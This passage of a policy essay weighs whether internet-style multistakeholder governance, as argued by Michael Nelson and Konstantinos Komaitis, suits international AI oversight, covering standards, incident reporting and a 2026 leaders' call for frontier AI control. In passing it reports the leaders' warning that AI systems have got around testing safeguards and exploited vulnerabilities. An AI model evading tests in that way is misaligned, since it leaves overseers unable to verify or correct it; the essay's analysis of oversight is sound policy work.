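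The stated goal has a different weakness, which is that a developer would be tempted to pick the most lenient test it could defend, and the regulator would struggle to compare models. On the internet, competition helps sort good approaches from bad because failure is visible. Etienne Chaponniere of the chipmaker Qualcomm noted that a telecom company can't ship a product that doesn't comply with the standard, since it wouldn't work with everyone else's, whereas AI safety standards usually arrive after the products. A model with a dangerous flaw may work well for the people paying for it. The people most at risk from a biological weapon are mostly not the model's customers, so they can't protect themselves by switching to another supplier.

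Rebecca Weiss, who runs the benchmarking organisation ML Commons, suggested using benchmarks to estimate how likely a risky behaviour is under stated conditions, and leaving whoever deploys the system to decide whether that is good enough. This makes sense for a shop's chatbot, where the shop bears much of the harm from a mistake. But the harm from a weapons risk falls on other people, so neither the developer nor the customer should set the limit. Weiss herself said that industry shouldn't decide alone what is good enough.

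A mixed rule would be better in this case, with the law setting the goal and the acceptable level of risk and developers free to use several tests. They would also all run one common test so that the regulator could compare results, and a technical body could replace that test without new legislation. Nelson's argument is a good reason to keep the questions out of the statute, but it doesn't justify letting each company decide how much danger is acceptable.

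### Companies that ignore a voluntary framework

The obvious objection to Nelson's favourite example, the NIST framework, is that it sets no minimum. NIST isn't a regulator, so a company can ignore the framework without breaking any rule. Barnhart said that protections against the most extreme AI risks can be quite costly, so a careful developer pays for them while a careless one saves the money. She therefore wanted the industry to use standards to "raise the floor" for everyone.

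Nelson has a partial answer, because his idea of standardization includes laws and purchasing rules as well as advice. The Cybersecurity Framework is optional for private businesses in general, but some companies require their suppliers to use it. A 2017 executive order made it compulsory for US federal agencies and required each agency head to send a risk management report to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Governments could similarly refuse to buy AI from developers that don't follow a recognised framework. They could also make developers publish their test results, in line with the transparency Nelson wants for apps that collect personal data.

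However, purchasing rules won't affect a developer with no government customers, and publication only helps if somebody can act on a bad result. Making a framework compulsory isn't enough either if each company still sets its own targets. For a few grave risks, a government would have to set the minimum itself and punish companies that fell below it. Nelson could accept this and still oppose single standards, since companies could choose how to meet the minimum. But he writes of "government-suggested goals", which companies could reject.

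## Whether the internet model suits international AI institutions

Nelson has said little in public about how to govern AI and does not appear to have proposed an international institution for it, even though the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists global governance among his areas of expertise.

His clearest remark, the complaint about laws to "fix AI" in the 2024 volume by Feigenbaum and colleagues, is part of one sentence at the start of a chapter on eleven issues that don't include AI regulation. He adds that South Korea and India, which take a more comprehensive approach to digital policy, could be better placed to benefit from emerging technologies, "whatever they may be". He mostly discusses AI as something that needs data. He writes that e-business, videoconferencing and digital libraries now supply the data behind new AI applications, and that machine learning could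 create jobs and save lives if governments and companies revamped their approach to privacy. At least in early 2024, he seems to have thought that good AI policy would largely follow from good data policy.

He also spoke about AI in 2040 at the IGF in Kyoto in October 2023, in a video listed as Imagining the Digital Future's *IGF Kyoto 2023*. An undated conference page, FWD50's *Michael Nelson*, advertises a session on "Scenarios for the datasphere". Their descriptions suggest that both talks were about possible futures rather than institutions.

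Nelson may also have put a question to a debate on AI governance at the IGF in June 2025. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025), a moderator relays a question from an online participant named Michael Nelson. He said that finance and the military were spending the most on AI and that "we know very little about their successes and failures", and he asked what the panel hoped and feared. The transcript gives no affiliation for him, so it doesn't confirm that he was Michael R. Nelson. Michael R. Nelson is a former member of the IGF's advisory group and might well ask such a question, but the name is common. The panel had little to say in reply. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta left finance and the military to others, and Jovan Kurbalija of the Diplo Foundation mentioned drones in Ukraine and Gaza and the UN's talks on autonomous weapons.

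### The argument from the internet to AI

Anyone who wants to use Nelson's work as a guide to AI institutions has to add a step that he hasn't taken in print. The whole argument would run:

1. The internet became a global network without a central authority to run it.
2. This worked because separate bodies did separate jobs, and people with the right skills could join them.
3. AI resembles the internet in the respects that made this work.
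4. So a network of specialised bodies should coordinate AI too, rather than one authority.

Nelson's 2006 essay supports the first two premises. He contrasts the internet's many bodies with the old telephone system and calls for the bodies that write the rules to be more open. The first premise needs a qualification because the US government oversaw ICANN until 2016.

Nelson's texts do not support the third premise. He connects AI to the internet through data, but one technology can supply the other with data without the two being alike or needing the same kind of governance.

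Others have argued directly that AI resembles the internet. Shortly after the Kyoto meeting, a speaker in a transcript published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government office, suggested extending the IGF's remit to AI, arguing that a language model is a highly compressed version of the internet that people can query offline. This is a fair point about where a model's knowledge comes from, but it has no bearing on whether a forum could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

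Internet specialists may also use this comparison because it is the one they know. A long-time participant in internet governance admits this in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. The participant writes that people in the field like to think about how to "impose those experiences on AI", while many who work on AI governance have never thought about internet governance.

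### Komaitis's version

The fullest recent case for the internet model is *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* by Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), who has long worked on internet policy. Komaitis starts from the same division of labour as Nelson but relies more on the history of internet security.

In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was fragmented. A coordination centre called CERT followed. Networks, industries and countries set up their own incident-response teams, and CERT never became a world authority on cybersecurity. In 1990 a body called FIRST began to connect the teams so that they could warn each other of problems they found. It now brings together government, commercial and academic teams.

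Komaitis wants something similar for AI, built on the safety and evaluation institutes that several governments have set up. They would test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a risk involving language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley had missed. Evaluations done in London and Nairobi should also be comparable. This would require common standards, safe ways to share sensitive information, accreditation for evaluators and controlled access to the models.

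Nelson says AI is "a very different technology" from the internet, with a far more concentrated architecture. He wants to prevent any single actor from controlling the knowledge needed to govern AI, but he doesn't want to recreate the IETF or ICANN or give every participant an equal seat.

This position is more moderate than the title suggests. Komaitis regards mandatory testing and incident reporting as essential, and he says only that a new international institution "deserves more thought". So he accepts that somebody will compel the developers. He wants to distribute expertise, which can be spread over many countries while each government keeps the power to say no. On this reading, the internet's history is a much better guide to how regulators should learn from one another than to how they should get companies to obey.

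### Four differences between AI and the internet

Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, has called the internet and AI "two different beasts". Luca Belli, a specialist in network neutrality, quoted him at a June 2025 workshop and contrasted the internet's open, decentralised architecture with AI's highly centralised one (Digital Watch, *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, 2025).

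The most important difference is probably in the incentives. The internet's rules are more or less self-enforcing, for the reason Chaponniere gave about telecom standards, while an AI developer that ignores a safety rule may get its product out sooner. Alejandro Pisanty, who has worked on the internet's core values, asked the workshop why OpenAI, Google and Meta would "come together and agree to limit themselves in some way".

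Cerf described new protocols that let AI agents exchange information with each other and with other software. Developers benefit from using them because an agent that can't communicate with other companies' systems is less useful. A body like the IETF or the W3C could handle such protocols well, and the W3C was already working on the effects of AI on the web. But agents that communicate smoothly aren't necessarily safe, and a shared protocol could help a harmful agent reach more systems. For safety, Cerf instead wanted rules based on the risk to users, with liability for providers and higher standards for uses such as medical diagnosis and financial advice.

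William Drake, another speaker at the workshop, doubted that the demand for international AI governance had the same basis as the demand for internet governance. He said participants couldn't "just assume" that there was a functional demand for it because the technology and the issues existed. The internet has a functional demand because messages go astray if two computers use the same address, so someone has to coordinate addresses regardless of what governments want. Nothing in AI breaks in this way when two countries test models differently. Many leaders have since called for international controls, but that demand is political and could fade after the next election.

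The second difference is concentration. Komaitis notes that a few companies control much of the computing power, capital and expertise, and that governments risk depending on those companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. Internet engineers could read the published protocols and point out mistakes, but outsiders can't examine a closed model that way unless its owner gives them access.

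Two speakers at the 2025 IGF thought people exaggerate this problem. Cerf said users specialise a language model to their own needs each time they interact with it. Kurbalija said China alone had 434 large language models, so the risk had moved from a few powerful systems to the wide use of many. Neither point does much to reduce the problem, because a user who adapts a model in conversation doesn't learn how its owner trained it, and having hundreds of ordinary models doesn't make the most capable ones easier to inspect.

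Concentration also makes central control easier, which supporters of the internet model tend to overlook. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for RAND, a US research organisation, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He wrote the study because people were already using their answers to "What is AI like?" to justify particular forms of governance. He highlights how governing physical assets differs from governing nonphysical ones, and what resources are needed to compete in developing each technology.

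Training a leading AI model takes a great many chips in large data centres, which inspectors could find and count, much as they count nuclear material. Once a developer publishes the finished model, anyone can copy the file, and controlling it becomes more like controlling encryption software. The nuclear comparison is therefore better for the training of the largest models, and the encryption comparison for models already in circulation. The internet comparison is most useful for the connections between AI systems, which is where Cerf applied it.

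Military use is the third difference. An open forum depends on participants sharing what they know, and armed forces mostly won't. In the introduction to their 2024 volume, Feigenbaum and Nelson write that successful digital policies will produce winners "in the global economy and on the battlefield", and hope for "deterrence through digital power". A government with this view has good reason to keep its best systems out of any open process. A treaty body wouldn't necessarily do better, since states often exempt their armed forces. But states can at least bargain over mutual inspection, as they have with nuclear weapons, whereas a forum has nothing to offer them in exchange for disclosure.

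The last difference, how much harm a single actor can do, is smaller than it first looks. The Morris worm was one program that disrupted a large part of the internet, which is why Komaitis uses it. The response teams he admires were created afterwards, which was workable because operators could clean their machines and reconnect them. Many AI failures can also be handled after they happen. If a company's model leaks customer data or breaks into a website, a quick warning from one institute to another will limit the damage. But a software update could not undo the harm from a pathogen made with a model's help. Harm of that kind has to be prevented by a check before the model is released, and the history of internet security contains no good example of such a check.

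### What the leaders' call would require

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published a joint appeal on the most capable AI models, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories warn that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries as supporters at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), and by mid-October Komaitis counted more than 30 countries, mostly European. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the initiative, according to Emarat Al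 Youm (*ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026).

The leaders want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. They also want to explore creating an international body to write standards, make verification possible and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. The table divides this work by the kind of body that could do it.

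| Function | What a forum could do | What a standards body could do | What needs an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Debate which risks matter most | Write and update test methods | Making developers run the tests |
| Independent evaluation | Help evaluators learn from each other | Set criteria for accrediting them | Making developers give them access |
| Common standards | Collect views on what is missing | Draft the standards | Making any of them compulsory |
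| Incident reporting | Pass on voluntary warnings | Define an incident and a report format | Requiring reports and punishing concealment |
| Verification | Air doubts about a developer's claims | Specify what counts as evidence | Inspecting sites and records |
| Convening states at thresholds | Host the meeting | Define how to measure the threshold | Binding states to a decision |

A body like those Nelson defends could do some of the work in every function, but part of each function depends on compulsion. Incident reporting is the closest to what has already been done for the internet, since FIRST has connected response teams for decades. But a response team usually wants help with an attack by somebody else, while an AI developer would often be reporting its own mistake. Jhalak Kakkar, who runs the Centre for Communication Governance in New Delhi, told the 2025 IGF that companies very often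 don't disclose harms that are apparent to them. If she is right, voluntary reports will be least complete for incidents that embarrass the companies reporting them.

Convening states may require some power to obtain evidence, even though it sounds like the easiest function because any forum can invite them. Suppose governments agree to meet whenever a model can plan and carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. A standards body writes the test, and a developer runs it privately and finds that its new model reaches the agreed threshold. The governments will meet only if the developer reports the result or an inspector discovers it, and the developer has a commercial reason to adjust the test conditions until the score drops.

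The governments then have to decide what to do. Engineers and campaigners should take part in the discussions, since they may know more about the model than the diplomats do. But an agreement to restrict it would have to bind states, and only states can make one. Kurbalija sensibly argued at the IGF that a process should ideally be both multilateral and multistakeholder. Where there is a trade-off, he said, people should make it openly, and say when they are choosing a multilateral solution because governments have their own responsibilities.

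The authority in the last column needn't be global. A national regulator can order tests, and a group of countries can make testing a condition of sale in their markets. However, most of the signatories are European, while most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. European regulators could keep an untested model off their own markets, but they couldn't inspect a laboratory in California or stop its owner from using the model there. That is the best argument for an international body with powers of verification, but such a body would only work if the United States and China agreed to join, and neither Komaitis's network nor the leaders' institution has an obvious way to make them join.

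Even people who want a strong authority have a reason to begin where Komaitis does. An inspectorate without its own experts would have to rely on AI companies' claims about what their models can do. Governments can train evaluators and agree on test methods now, without a treaty, and a later authority could use both.

According to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies met in Paris on 9 November 2026 and promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. This multistakeholder agreement shows that companies will make commitments in such a setting, but its value depends on whether the developers keep their promises when a test result threatens a launch.

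### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

The United Nations already has an AI body much like the IGF. The General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325, and it met in July 2026. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes it as a platform for governments and "all relevant stakeholders" to discuss international cooperation and share best practices and lessons learned. A body with that remit could take on the forum's share of the work in the table, but little of the rest.

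Discussion is useful at this stage. Claybaugh told the 2025 IGF that experts lacked scientific agreement about AI's risks and how to measure them, and Vermeer finds consensus on norms to be a theme in the history of all four technologies. Claybaugh also said that Meta's staff use what they hear at the forum to inform the company's direction. Nelson claims that the IGF has this effect, and Claybaugh was in a position to know. But she had just argued that the debate should pay more attention to opportunity and innovation, so she may also have preferred a forum because it can't impose rules on Meta.

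The scientific panel on AI could help with the disagreement about risks. Member states called for both the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an earlier UN agreement. A panel can settle arguments about published evidence better than a large meeting can. But as with any outside evaluation of closed models, the most important results may be in a company's private files.

The leaders' call came only two months after the dialogue met. The signatories evidently wanted more than another place to talk, although they asked only to explore creating an institution. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick 2024), by two of Nelson's Carnegie colleagues, had predicted this kind of untidy arrangement, a "regime complex" of several institutions with different functions instead of a single body for AI. This superficially resembles how the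 internet is governed, but the internet's bodies had to make their work fit together or the network would have failed. Nothing similar will force a UN panel, a group of European governments and a voluntary pledge by companies to fit together, and verification could easily be left out of all three.
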